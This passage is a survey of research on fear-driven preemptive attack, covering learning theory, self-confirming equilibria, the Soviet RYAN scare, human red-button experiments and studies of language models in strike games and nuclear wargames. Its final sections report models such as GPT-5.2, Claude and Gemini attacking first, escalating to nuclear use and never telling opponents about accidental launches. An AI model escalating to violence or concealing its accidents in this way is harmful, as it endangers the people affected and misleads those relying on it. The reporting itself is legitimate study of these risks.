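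A learner can reach a stable model while knowing very little about how the other side responds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that this works however the data respond, provided the learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This guarantee does little to prevent war when war is one of the stable points. To find the optimum, the learner needs a good model of the response, and *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* reports that every method available in 2022 relied on strong assumptions about it. Old data are a poor substitute because, as *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) explains, a new model can change the patterns that the old data show.

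In performative reinforcement learning, the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the agent's policy. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all earlier work on this problem settled for stable policies rather than optimal ones.

### Uncertainty sets that respond to decisions

A planner can also keep planning for the worst case but let the uncertainty set depend on its decision x, writing U(x) instead of U. Nohadani and Sharma (2016), in *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, give the example of a traveller choosing a route. Any road may turn out up to 50 per cent longer than expected, though not all of them at once. The route with the shortest expected length, 95, could turn out to be 127. An ordinary robust planner takes a route with an expected length of 97.4 and a worst case of about 110. If the traveller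 can reduce the uncertainty on one road in advance, so that it is at most 10 per cent longer than expected, a third route becomes best, with an expected length of 95.3 and a worst case of about 108.

The traveller has to know how much each decision shrinks the set. Nohadani and Sharma represent this influence with a matrix and suggest estimating it from data or from the context. Roads don't react to the traveller the way people might, so the estimate should hold up reasonably well. When the uncertainty is about people, the planner may have to guess the form of their reaction. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) describes a pricing study in which the seller doesn't know how demand depends on price. The researchers take a family of downward-sloping demand curves, based on past sales, and plan for the worst of them.

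Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, do something similar for performative prediction. They start from a best guess at how the data respond to each model. For every model, they allow the true data to differ from that guess by up to ρ, then choose the model with the smallest worst-case loss. Because the guess depends on the model, the set of allowed distributions changes with the decision, as in the last two columns of the table. If the true response is within ρ of the guess, the real loss is at most the worst-case loss. Xue and Sun argue that this method sacrifices little performance when the guess is nearly right and helps substantially when it is moderately or badly wrong. The planner still needs the guess and some idea of how wrong it could be.

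### Committing in public

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. Perdomo and colleagues show that when a bank publishes a credit-scoring rule and applicants adjust to it, the bank's best rule in the Stackelberg game is also its performative optimum. The first-strike game becomes a Stackelberg game if B sees A's move before choosing, and A then does best to wait. Some planners for automated cars similarly account for their influence on human drivers.

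The leader has to know the follower's payoffs and trust the follower to act on them. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) relaxes this by planning for the worst among replies that fall slightly short of the followers' best. This gives a very different result from maxmin. If A commits to waiting and B strikes with probability y, B's expected payoff is 10 − 4y. If B may fall short of its best payoff of 10 by at most 1, then y is at most 0.25, and A is sure of an expected payoff of at least 7.5 by waiting, compared with 2 by striking.

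A would keep waiting until it had to allow B a shortfall of 3.2. At a shortfall of 4, the set contains everything B could do, so the planner is a maxmin player again. In between, the set still includes foolish and careless counterparts, but not one that would ruin itself to do harm. The planner must be right that B's payoffs are those of a benign agent.

### Shaping another learner

If the other agent is also learning, the planner's conduct affects what it learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, LOLA, that takes this into account. They compare it with a naive learner, which adjusts its policy in whatever direction raises its own return and treats the other agent as fixed. A LOLA agent works in three steps:

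1. It predicts how a naive opponent would change its policy after the current round of play.
2. It estimates its own return against the changed opponent.
3. It adjusts its own policy to raise that return, counting the effect of its adjustment on what the opponent learns.

Suppose both agents in the first-strike game currently strike with probability 0.7. That is just above the 2/3 threshold, so a naive A gains 0.2 per unit increase in its own strike probability. B reasons in the same way, and both drift into permanent war. A LOLA agent adds a correction, which is the product of three numbers. A loses 5.8 per unit increase in B's strike probability, B's incentive to strike rises by 6 per unit increase in A's, and B's assumed learning step is, say, 0.1. The correction is −5.8 × 6 × 0.1, or about −3.5, which outweighs the 0.2. A therefore strikes less often, and if B is a LOLA agent too, both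 end up at peace.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 a round and mutual defection gives −2. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by learning to repeat the other's last move. In a more complicated game where two agents collect coloured coins, LOLA agents picked up coins of their own colour, the cooperative choice, about 80 per cent of the time, while naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

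A LOLA agent needs the opponent's payoffs, exact policy parameters and learning rule. When Foerster and colleagues replaced the parameters with a model fitted to the opponent's observed moves, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60 per cent.

LOLA assumes its opponent is a naive learner, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls this an inconsistency in the method. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) describes a game in which each LOLA agent presses forward because it expects the other to give way, and both end up worse off. So a planner that accounts for its influence on others can still be aggressive if it overestimates that influence.

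Later methods assume less about the opponent. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes methods like LOLA, which build the opponent's learning rule into the agent's own updates, from methods that learn by trial how their actions affect an opponent over many rounds. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes no assumption about how the opponent learns. Its agents played half their Prisoner's Dilemma matches against other learners and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies, without knowing which was which. They learned to work out during a match what kind of partner they had, and to cooperate with each other. When the researchers identified each partner in advance, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents defected instead.

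In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a learning rule that uses only the agent's own payoffs and what it observes in play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, copies of their agent cooperated with each other in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds.

The same agent, when trained only on the Prisoner's Dilemma, did less well in a stag hunt, the game closest to the first-strike game. It earned more than each opponent but came only fifth in the tournament, because an agent out-earns its opponent by hunting hare while the other hunts stag, which gives up the larger prize from hunting stag together. A version trained on the stag hunt against copies of itself did learn to cooperate. In Chicken, two of the rival shaping methods had learned to drive straight. The new agent did not yield to them, so it usually crashed into them.

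### The case for a fixed set

All these tools depend on a model of how the other side reacts, and the other side may have an interest in making that model wrong. Weis and colleagues demonstrated the danger by freezing an agent that had learned to adapt to its partners and training a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it by leading it to cooperate on unfair terms. Lee and colleagues found the same with a naive learner. By the end of its matches with their agent, the naive learner's average reward had halved, and it cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds while their agent cooperated in only 16.4 per cent.

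A planner with a fixed set could not have been lured into this bad bargain, because it assumes defection from the start, whatever the other side does. But it would also have missed the 99.8 per cent cooperation that two copies of the more responsive agent achieved.

False reassurance is most dangerous when a single mistake does great harm. Suppose A reassures B, as in the table, and concludes that the chance of attack is now at most 0.1. If B is a predator that has only pretended to calm down, A loses 0.5 by making the gesture and gets nothing from the encounter. If A had kept the fixed set, it would have armed and got 1.5. Experience with honest counterparts would not have warned A, because a predator has a reason to imitate them only once A begins to reward their behaviour.

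Fixed sets are also easier to compute with. Nohadani and Sharma prove that letting a set depend on decisions can turn a quickly solvable problem into an NP-complete one, for which no fast general method is known.

These are good reasons to distrust signs of friendliness, but they don't justify ignoring provocation. A cautious designer could let the set grow when the agent does something alarming, but not shrink when the other side seems reassured. In the table, this sets the limit at 0.4 after reassurance and 0.8 after arming. Doing nothing is then best, with a worst case of 6, compared with 5.5 and 3.2 for the other two options. This agent neither arms nor relies on B's goodwill. But a predator could exploit this rule too, by acting alarmed at every defence the agent considers until the agent has none.

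## How hostile beliefs survive untested

In the last section, A armed itself, which turned a peaceful B into an attacker and made A's fear accurate. A fear of attack can also stay false indefinitely if the frightened agent's actions keep it from seeing evidence against the fear.

Whether a mistaken belief that others are hostile survives depends on what an attacker learns by attacking. In the first-strike game, A could not stay wrong about B for long. A gets 6 from striking if B was waiting and 2 if B was attacking, so it can work out B's choice from its own payoff. After a run of 6s, A would realise that B always waits and that it could get 10 by waiting too.

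Suppose instead that A can strike before the other side has done anything. A meets a series of newcomers from the same foreign population, each of them once. If A strikes, it gets 5 for certain and the newcomer gets 0. If A waits, the newcomer chooses between peace, which gives both of them 10, and an attack, which gives the newcomer 6 and A 0. All the newcomers would choose peace, but A thinks they would attack. So A strikes every one of them, collects 5 each time, and never sees evidence against its belief. The newcomers it strikes never return, and later ones don't learn what happened to them, so A's strikes don't make anyone hostile either.

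### Beliefs that only have to fit what the agent sees

A's situation is a self-confirming equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define this as a state in which each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct for every situation that arises in play. Beliefs about what others would do in situations that never arise can be false, because no player observes anything that contradicts them.

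A Nash equilibrium also requires each strategy to be a best response to what the others would really do, including the choices they never get to make. A's policy fails this test, because a benign newcomer would choose peace and A would gain 5 by waiting. If the newcomers did intend to attack, the same policy would be part of a Nash equilibrium. The record of play would be the same in both cases, with A striking and getting 5 every time.

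Game theorists have tried to work out when a self-confirming equilibrium must produce the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg claimed that a property they called consistency, together with some conditions on beliefs, was enough. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) disproved the claim with a counterexample.

A could correct its mistake by reasoning if it knew the newcomers' payoffs, since a newcomer gets 10 from peace and only 6 from attacking. Self-confirming equilibrium does not assume that players know each other's payoffs. *Ambiguity Attitudes and Self-Confirming Equilibrium in Sequential Games* (Battigalli, Catonini and colleagues, 2018) also studies a stricter version, in which players know the relevant features of each other's payoffs and expect each other to act on them. That version would rule out A's belief, which survives among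 strangers because A is unsure what they want.

### Known odds and unknown odds

An agent that dislikes unknown odds has a further reason to keep its current strategy. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, consider large populations whose members meet at random and play the same game many times. A player who keeps using one strategy learns how often it leads to each payoff, but the odds for strategies he has never tried stay unknown. The more he dislikes unknown odds, the less attractive those strategies are to him, while his current strategy stays as attractive as before. Battigalli and colleagues prove that as players become more ambiguity-averse, every existing self-confirming equilibrium remains one and new ones can appear.

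Their example is a player who can take a sure payoff or go to one of two games of Matching Pennies. With the sure payoff set at 1.25, the options are:

| Option | Payoff if he wins | Payoff if he loses | Average if opponents split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payoff | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Low-stakes game | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| High-stakes game | 4 | 0 | 2 |

A player who weighs probabilities will always end up in the high-stakes game, because whatever he thinks the opponents there will do, at least one of heads and tails gives him an expected payoff of 2 or more. A moderately ambiguity-averse player who has spent years in the low-stakes game knows that it averages 1.5 but doesn't know the odds in the high-stakes game, so he may never switch. A maxmin player takes the sure payoff of 1.25 because the worst cases in the two games are 1 and 0, and so he learns nothing about either game.

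To cover the range between these players, Battigalli and colleagues use the smooth ambiguity criterion. The player lists the ways the opposing population might behave and calculates an action's expected payoff under each. He then applies a function that makes low payoffs count for more, and takes a weighted average of the results. In another example, they use the function U^(1/α), where α measures ambiguity aversion and α = 1 gives the ordinary expected payoff.

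Suppose A thinks the newcomers are all hostile with probability h and all benign otherwise. By this formula, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − h)^α to A. Striking is worth 5 whatever α is, because its payoff is certain.

| A's ambiguity aversion | A strikes if its belief in hostility is above |
|---|---|
| None (α = 1) | 50% |
| α = 2 | 29% |
| α = 5 | 13% |
| α = 10 | 7% |
| Maxmin | 0% |

An agent with no ambiguity aversion can also get stuck in this game if it believes strongly enough that others are hostile. With ambiguity aversion, a much weaker suspicion has the same effect.

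Considering a wider range of possibilities can also keep an agent from testing its beliefs, even if its attitude to ambiguity stays the same. Pozzi (2025), in *Certainty Crises, Ambiguity Aversion and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, finds that players who start to consider more extreme possibilities are more likely to stick with what they have done before, to their own detriment, even if they are only mildly ambiguity-averse. If A knew that exactly 60 per cent of newcomers were benign, waiting would be worth 6 and A would wait. If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that all of them are benign and a 40 per cent chance that none are, waiting still averages 6, but an agent with α = 2 values it at only 3.6 and strikes.

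These results assume that players can observe their own payoffs. If a player's choice of action also doesn't affect what they learn about the others, every self-confirming equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, which is why A's mistake could not last in the first-strike game. Ambiguity aversion also adds no equilibria when players can commit to a random choice. In the example above, a player who let a coin pick their side in the high-stakes game would have an expected payoff of 2 whatever the opponents did, so nobody would accept less.

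The rule that ambiguity aversion increases the number of equilibria can also fail in games where a player moves more than once. An ambiguity-averse player may not want to carry out the later steps of its own plan, which changes how attractive it is to depart from its usual course. In their paper on sequential games, Battigalli and colleagues show that the rule still holds if no player moves more than once in any course of play, as in the newcomer game. They also show that ambiguity-averse players can get stuck in any outcome that can trap players who simply weigh probabilities.

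### What a test would cost

Because the newcomers are all alike, A could find out whether they are hostile by waiting once. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that they are hostile and expects to meet N of them.

- If A strikes them all, it gets 5N.
- If A waits for the first one and the newcomers are benign, it can wait for all the others too, and gets 10N.
- If A waits for the first one and the newcomers are hostile, it gets 0 in that round and goes back to striking, for a total of 5(N − 1).

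The test therefore has an expected payoff of 0.1 × 10N + 0.9 × 5(N − 1), or 5.5N − 4.5. This is more than the 5N that A expects without testing when N is greater than 9. With 100 newcomers, A expects 545.5 if it tests and 500 if it doesn't, even though it thinks the test will probably go badly.

In general, testing pays if N is greater than

(odds that the newcomers are hostile) × (cost of one attack) / (gain from one round of peace).

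The odds of an attack here are 9 to 1. If A holds off and is attacked, it loses the 5 it would have had from striking, and if there is peace, it gains 5 a round. Holding off is therefore worthwhile only if A expects more than 9 newcomers. If an attack left A with −40 instead of 0, the loss would be 45, and A would have to expect more than 81.

| A's belief in hostility | Newcomers needed if an attack leaves A with 0 | Newcomers needed if it leaves A with −40 |
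|---|---|---|
| 50% | more than 1 | more than 9 |
| 90% | more than 9 | more than 81 |
| 99% | more than 99 | more than 891 |

If A does not know how long the series will last and instead discounts later payoffs by a factor of γ per round, 1/(1 − γ) replaces N. When A is 90 per cent sure that the other agent is hostile, it tests that belief if γ is above about 0.89, or above about 0.988 if an attack leaves A with a payoff of −40.

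A maxmin agent never tests, however long the series. In the worst case the newcomers are hostile, and testing then yields 5N − 5 while striking yields 5N.

A partial pessimist can still learn. If A gives equal weight to its forecast and the worst case, its 90 per cent belief that newcomers are hostile rises to 95 per cent, and it tests if it expects more than 19 newcomers. An agent that minimises its worst regret tests for even fewer newcomers. If it never tests and the newcomers are benign, it misses out on 5N, whereas it loses 5 if a test fails. It therefore tests if it expects more than one newcomer, or more than nine if an attack would leave it with −40.

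The calculation assumes that A survives a failed test and can use what it has learned. If an attack would destroy A, with no payoffs afterwards, the test yields 10N with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. This averages N, against 5N from striking, so a longer series doesn't make testing the better choice. A should test only if it thinks the newcomers are more likely than not to be benign. Refusing to test therefore isn't always a sign of excessive pessimism.

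### Why cautious agents learn less

In *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019) show that agents can get stuck with untested beliefs even when they care about the future and know that their choices determine what they find out.

In their running example, an urn contains black, green and yellow balls, and a bettor knows only that a third of them are black. In each round he bets on a colour, wins 1 if a ball of that colour comes out, and finds out only whether he has won. He thinks it equally likely that yellow balls make up none, a third or two thirds of the total.

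A bettor who picks black wins a third of the time and learns nothing. He estimates that yellow also wins a third of the time, but he would learn from betting on it. After a win, he would put the chance of yellow at 5/9. If he weighs probabilities and cares at all about later rounds, he therefore has a reason to try yellow, and doing so doesn't lower his expected winnings. A sufficiently ambiguity-averse bettor picks black in every round, even if two thirds of the balls are yellow.

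Battigalli and colleagues prove that if an agent who weighs probabilities would not experiment, an ambiguity-averse agent with the same beliefs would not either. When only one action has unknown odds, as waiting does in the newcomer game, they also show that the ambiguity-averse agent settles on an action at least as fast and is less likely to settle on the one that is actually best. They call the situations where such agents get stuck "certainty traps".

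According to Battigalli and colleagues, someone who dislikes unknown odds does little to find them out but would typically pay more than others for the information if it were for sale. In their model it isn't, and the only way to get it is to take the action whose odds are unknown. They report that experiments by Anderson (2012) fit this account, because his subjects experimented too little given what they would pay for the same information.

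Their model leaves out the agent's effect on others' future behaviour. Their results on how fast agents settle also depend on only one action having unknown odds, as they show with another example. A bettor can make a bold bet that pays 10 or nothing, make a modest bet that pays 5 in good conditions and 4 in bad ones, or refuse to bet and get 4.2. He thinks good and bad conditions are equally likely. Conditions are actually good, so the bold bet wins nine times in ten.

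A moderately ambiguity-averse bettor chooses the modest bet, gets 5, realises that conditions are good and bets boldly from then on. An impatient bettor who only weighs probabilities starts with the bold bet. One time in ten he loses, concludes that conditions are probably bad, and never bets again. Caution helps here because the cautious bet is also the most informative. Battigalli and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice. In the newcomer game, A's cautious option would be the most informative if A could exchange signals with newcomers from a safe distance and learn their intentions from the replies, but a hostile newcomer would have good reason to send a friendly reply.

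### One bad experience

So far the newcomers have all been alike. If they vary, an agent can try waiting, happen to meet a hostile one, and wrongly conclude that waiting is a bad choice in general. Jerker Denrell and James March described this kind of error in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. A learner that repeats what has worked and drops what hasn't will be biased against risky and unfamiliar options, because it stops collecting evidence about an option once it looks bad.

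Suppose 80 per cent of newcomers are benign and the rest attack. Waiting then has an average payoff of 8, compared with 5 for striking. A waits until its average payoff from waiting falls below 5, then always strikes. If the first newcomer attacks, which happens one time in five, A never waits again. A can also stop waiting later if enough newcomers attack, which brings its total chance of stopping for good to one in four.

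Good luck misleads A only briefly. If 80 per cent of newcomers were hostile and the first happened to be benign, A would wait to see how the next few behaved and soon find out its mistake. An agent that trusts too much tests its belief by acting on it, but one that trusts too little cannot, because it has no further contact with the people it is wrong about.

Offline reinforcement learning produces a similar bias by design, because it lowers the scores of actions that are rare in the log. In the earlier example, striking scored 5.5 after 400 trials and waiting scored 5 after 4. If the resulting policy is used to collect the next log and strikes 400 more times, striking scores about 5.65 and waiting still scores 5, so the new data widens the gap in favor of striking. Learners that can experiment often add the margin for uncertainty instead of subtracting it, which would give waiting a score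 of 15 and striking 6.5. They keep trying an unfamiliar action until they have enough evidence that it is bad, which does little harm in a simulator but can do great harm with armed strangers.

### The Soviet search for signs of attack

A government that can't safely test a rival's intentions can try to learn them through spies. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing a nuclear attack, and the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a worldwide search for signs of it. They called the operation RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

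Much of what historians know about the programme comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He and the historian Christopher Andrew published a collection of Moscow's instructions in 1991. Officers in London had to watch for lights burning late in government buildings, unusual numbers of parked cars and blood drives. According to Gordievsky, his colleagues mostly did not believe an attack was coming, but they reported what Moscow had asked for, and Moscow became more alarmed by the reports.

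This differed from the newcomer game because Moscow waited, and each day without an attack was some evidence that one was not imminent. But it was little evidence about whether a rival was preparing to attack later. The information Moscow gathered was also slanted, since its officers were looking for signs of war and had little reason to report that things were normal. East German files contain reports from the programme dated as late as 1989.

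The dispute over how dangerous this was centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984, since declassified, concluded that Soviet leaders did not really fear an imminent conflict. A 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, criticised that conclusion and found that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The researcher Nate Jones, who published many of the documents, also thinks the danger was real.

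Other historians, including Vojtech Mastny and Simon Miles, are sceptical. Miles's 2020 article, *The War Scare That Wasn't*, relies on Warsaw Pact records. Gordievsky's own account gives the sceptics some support, because when officers file warnings they don't believe, the archives can show alarm that few people felt. His account also leaves open how seriously the reports were taken by the leaders who would have decided whether to strike.

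## What people and language models do when they can strike first

Historians can only estimate how afraid Soviet leaders were. In a laboratory, researchers can give some people a reason to fear an attack and others none, then compare how often each group strikes. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments for more than a decade, and researchers have since put language models in similar situations.

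### The red button

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced a game close to the first-strike game. Two strangers each sit at a computer with a red button on the screen. If neither presses it before time runs out, both keep all their money. A player who presses it pays a little, while the other player loses much more and can no longer press. According to Hey Sigmund's *What Lies Beneath*, a popular account of the study, each player kept 1,500 points if neither attacked, paid 100 to attack and lost 1,000 if attacked.

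Greed can't explain an attack in this game, because attacking a peaceful opponent leaves the attacker with 1,400 points instead of 1,500. Spite could, since the attack leaves the victim with only 500 and some people may give up points to come out ahead. To test for spite, the researchers gave some participants an opponent who had no button. Only one of these 26 participants attacked, compared with nearly half when both players had a button. Almost everyone whose opponent had no button therefore behaved like a benign agent, and fear accounts for most of the difference between the groups.

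In her thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic writes that the players could not reasonably expect each other to want to attack. But they had good reason to expect an attack, whatever the other player wanted. If two players who both press are equally likely to be first, the strike threshold is 100/(100 + 450), or about 18 per cent. When half of all opponents attack, pressing the button earns 1,175 points on average and waiting earns 1,000. Frightened players were roughly right about the others, who were also frightened, but together they gave up the 1,500 points each would have earned if nobody had pressed.

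Someone who weighed the odds and thought one opponent in five would attack had enough reason to press the button, even without assuming the worst. The experiment shows that people attack out of fear, but it can't show whether they estimated the danger or ignored the odds.

### Groups and lone opponents

Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, repeated the game with 399 students in Japan, some of whom played in groups of three. Each person started with 500 yen. Attacking cost 100 yen and being attacked cost 400. These payoffs raise the strike threshold to 40 per cent. The groups had five minutes to talk before playing. Most of those who attacked did so within the first second, so they had evidently decided in advance.

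The researchers expected more attacks against groups because they thought groups were more frightening than individuals. The table gives the attack rates that their test statistics imply, with 50 decisions in each row. The last two columns are average payoffs in yen per person, calculated from how often the opponents in that row attacked.

| Who decides | Opponent | Attacked | Payoff from attacking | Payoff from waiting |
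|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | One person | 42% | 337 | 332 |
| One person | Group of three | 34% | 292 | 212 |
| Group of three | One person | 72% | 349 | 364 |
| Group of three | Group of three | 44% | 334 | 324 |

Groups facing one person attacked far more than anyone else, although they were the only ones who would have earned more by waiting. People facing a group alone had the strongest reason to attack but did so least. Mifune and colleagues suggest that groups may have felt more threatened because a lone attacker could cost them 1,200 yen in total, three times what the group could cost the attacker. Or the groups may have believed, wrongly, that a person facing three opponents would be frightened enough to attack first.

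Comparing the two experiments, which had different payoffs, gives a rough check on how people decide. The strike threshold more than doubled, from 18 to 40 per cent, but the attack rate between individuals fell only from nearly 50 to 42 per cent. If people were weighing the odds, the attack rate should have fallen noticeably further, unless they expected almost everyone or almost nobody to attack. The comparison is weak because the experiments had different participants and stakes.

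Other experiments have also found that fear matters, with some exceptions. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) again found, with 176 participants, that fear led to attacks and spite did not. The researchers divided participants into minimal groups, which have no history or shared interests, and participants attacked members of the other group no more often than members of their own. In Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk's *What makes people go to war?* (2016), people attacked another group preemptively if it might threaten their own, and removing the threat led to complete peace.

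*Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) reports mixed results from three group experiments. In the first, a potential threat made participants feel intense fear, and also hope, but did not change how often they attacked. In the other two, where the groups had features of real groups such as leaders or punishment, people who felt threatened tended to strike first.

Players have time to build trust when a game lasts many rounds. In Abbink and de Haan's *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (2014), two players accumulated earnings over many rounds. In any round, either could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all earnings, earned much less from then on and could not retaliate. Abbink and de Haan used four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust considerably reduced hostility. Abbink, Dong and Huang's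 *Preventive Wars* (2022) studied a different motive, in which a declining player could fight a rising one before the balance shifted. Talking and repeated dealings also made attacks less likely in that game.

All of these experiments involved strangers at computers and small sums of money. They are good evidence that fear alone can make people who want peace attack, but not evidence of how often a government would do the same.

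### Language models with an attack option

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) gave a similar choice to four language models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each period, two agents run by the same model chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The agents did not know that the game would stop after ten periods.

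Of the 80 games in the basic version, 65 per cent ended in war, almost always in the first period. About half the wars began with both sides attacking and half with only one, so roughly half of all the agents attacked. This is similar to the human rate, but the games were different. The prompt ranked attacking a peaceful opponent as the best outcome and peace as the second best, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so an agent could attack out of greed as easily as out of fear.

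Chupilkin then changed one condition at a time, again with 80 games each:

| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents, known to last ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can send public messages | 42.5% |

The messages were not binding, so an agent could promise peace and attack anyway. The messages still prevented about a third of the wars, and most of the remaining wars began with one side attacking alone.

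The models also wrote private reasons for each choice. In the basic game, these were split between arguments for striking first as a precaution and attempts to keep cooperation going. The precautionary arguments are some evidence of fear, though a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. A more direct test would rank peace above every other outcome, which would turn the game into the first-strike game. None of Chupilkin's variations changed the ranking.

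### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Researchers have also put language models into wargames, which *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) describes as simulated conflicts where the participants' decisions affect what happens next. An early study of five off-the-shelf models found escalation that was hard to predict, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

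The best-known recent example is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. One country had the better nuclear arsenal and the other the larger army.

In every turn, each model went through the same steps:

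1. It assessed the situation and how far it could trust the opponent.
2. It forecast the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match.

Both sides acted at once, each choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but did not show the models the scores. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, usually in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game.

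In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side took an action scored at 450 or above, which Payne counts as using tactical nuclear weapons. This count includes the options at 850 and 950, which are threats against cities and preparations to strike them, not uses of nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation randomly turned some nuclear-level actions into more extreme ones. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground.

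Nuclear use seldom made the other side back down, though accounts of the study differ on how often it did. In the paper, opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of all nuclear-level actions, a category that includes alerts and threats, and after 18 per cent of those scored at 450 or above. An appendix lists only 4 cases out of 28 in the latter group, or 14 per cent. Payne's online summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), gives 25 per cent for tactical nuclear use, and King's College London repeated that figure.

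The random accidents come closest to testing how the models interpret each other's intentions. They happened in 18 of the 21 games. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, and no model ever told the other side, although the prompt suggested that it might. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, and GPT-5.2 attributed one to Claude's "consistent escalation bias". An unexplained accident is weak evidence of bad intentions, but a model that gets no explanation has little other evidence.

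The models also differed in how much hostility they expected. Gemini's forecasts overestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 55 points, while GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43 and Claude was almost unbiased. Gemini won a third of its games, the fewest of the three. Suspicion may not explain its losses, since Gemini also made the least predictable moves.

### Told that hesitation means annihilation

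In one of Payne's seven scenarios, which is about preemption, both leaders get the same briefing. It says that the opponent is preparing a massive nuclear strike and may launch within hours. It also says that the side that strikes first will probably survive, that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation", and that failing to act preemptively means "certain destruction". Each leader is therefore told that the other is about to attack before either has done anything.

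The published rules do not make the threat true. A side that waits is struck only if the other model decides to strike. The game ends after 15 turns, and if nobody has won by then, the side with more territory wins.

The three models responded differently:

- Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on GPT-5.2 by the fourth turn. It explained that "the window for preemptive action is closing", which is almost word for word what the briefing says. It also cited its opponent's conduct, since GPT-5.2 had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row and was gradually using more nuclear weapons.
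- GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out war, and a random accident turned it into an attack. Payne reports that in earlier rounds, without an enforced deadline, it had de-escalated even when told that survival depended on striking first.
- Claude, playing Gemini, began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It reasoned that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on a mistake could cause the very war it feared. Gemini de-escalated in response. Claude then built up pressure gradually and won.

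Claude's game shows that the briefing was wrong about what happens to a side that hesitates. The game also shows that a model can doubt a premise when the prompt gives it grounds to. The briefing claimed high confidence, but the country's profile rated its intelligence as moderate, and Claude believed the profile. Even so, Claude's actions reached 850, the threat against cities, in 10 of its 14 games.

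GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that the deadline mattered at least as much as the fear. Against other models, it lost all four games in scenarios without a deadline and won six of eight in scenarios with one. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story around it. He also says that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about every finding.

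Another difficulty is that these games are adversarial. Payne describes the contest for territory as one where one side's gain is the other's loss. He also designated one side as the aggressor in every game, so a model that assumed its opponent was out to take its territory was right.

### When nobody is told to win

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected their AI players to escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The players could write any move instead of choosing from a list.

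In the first version of the game, both sides set their own aims. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, which shifted the balance in its favour. Both sides again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

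The second version is more interesting for preemption because new weapons on one side should make the other more afraid, yet they did not lead to a first strike. League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets rather than the models' own dispositions. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had offered a different explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). As League and Dawson quote them, the text that models learn from is full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy and has relatively little about de-escalation.

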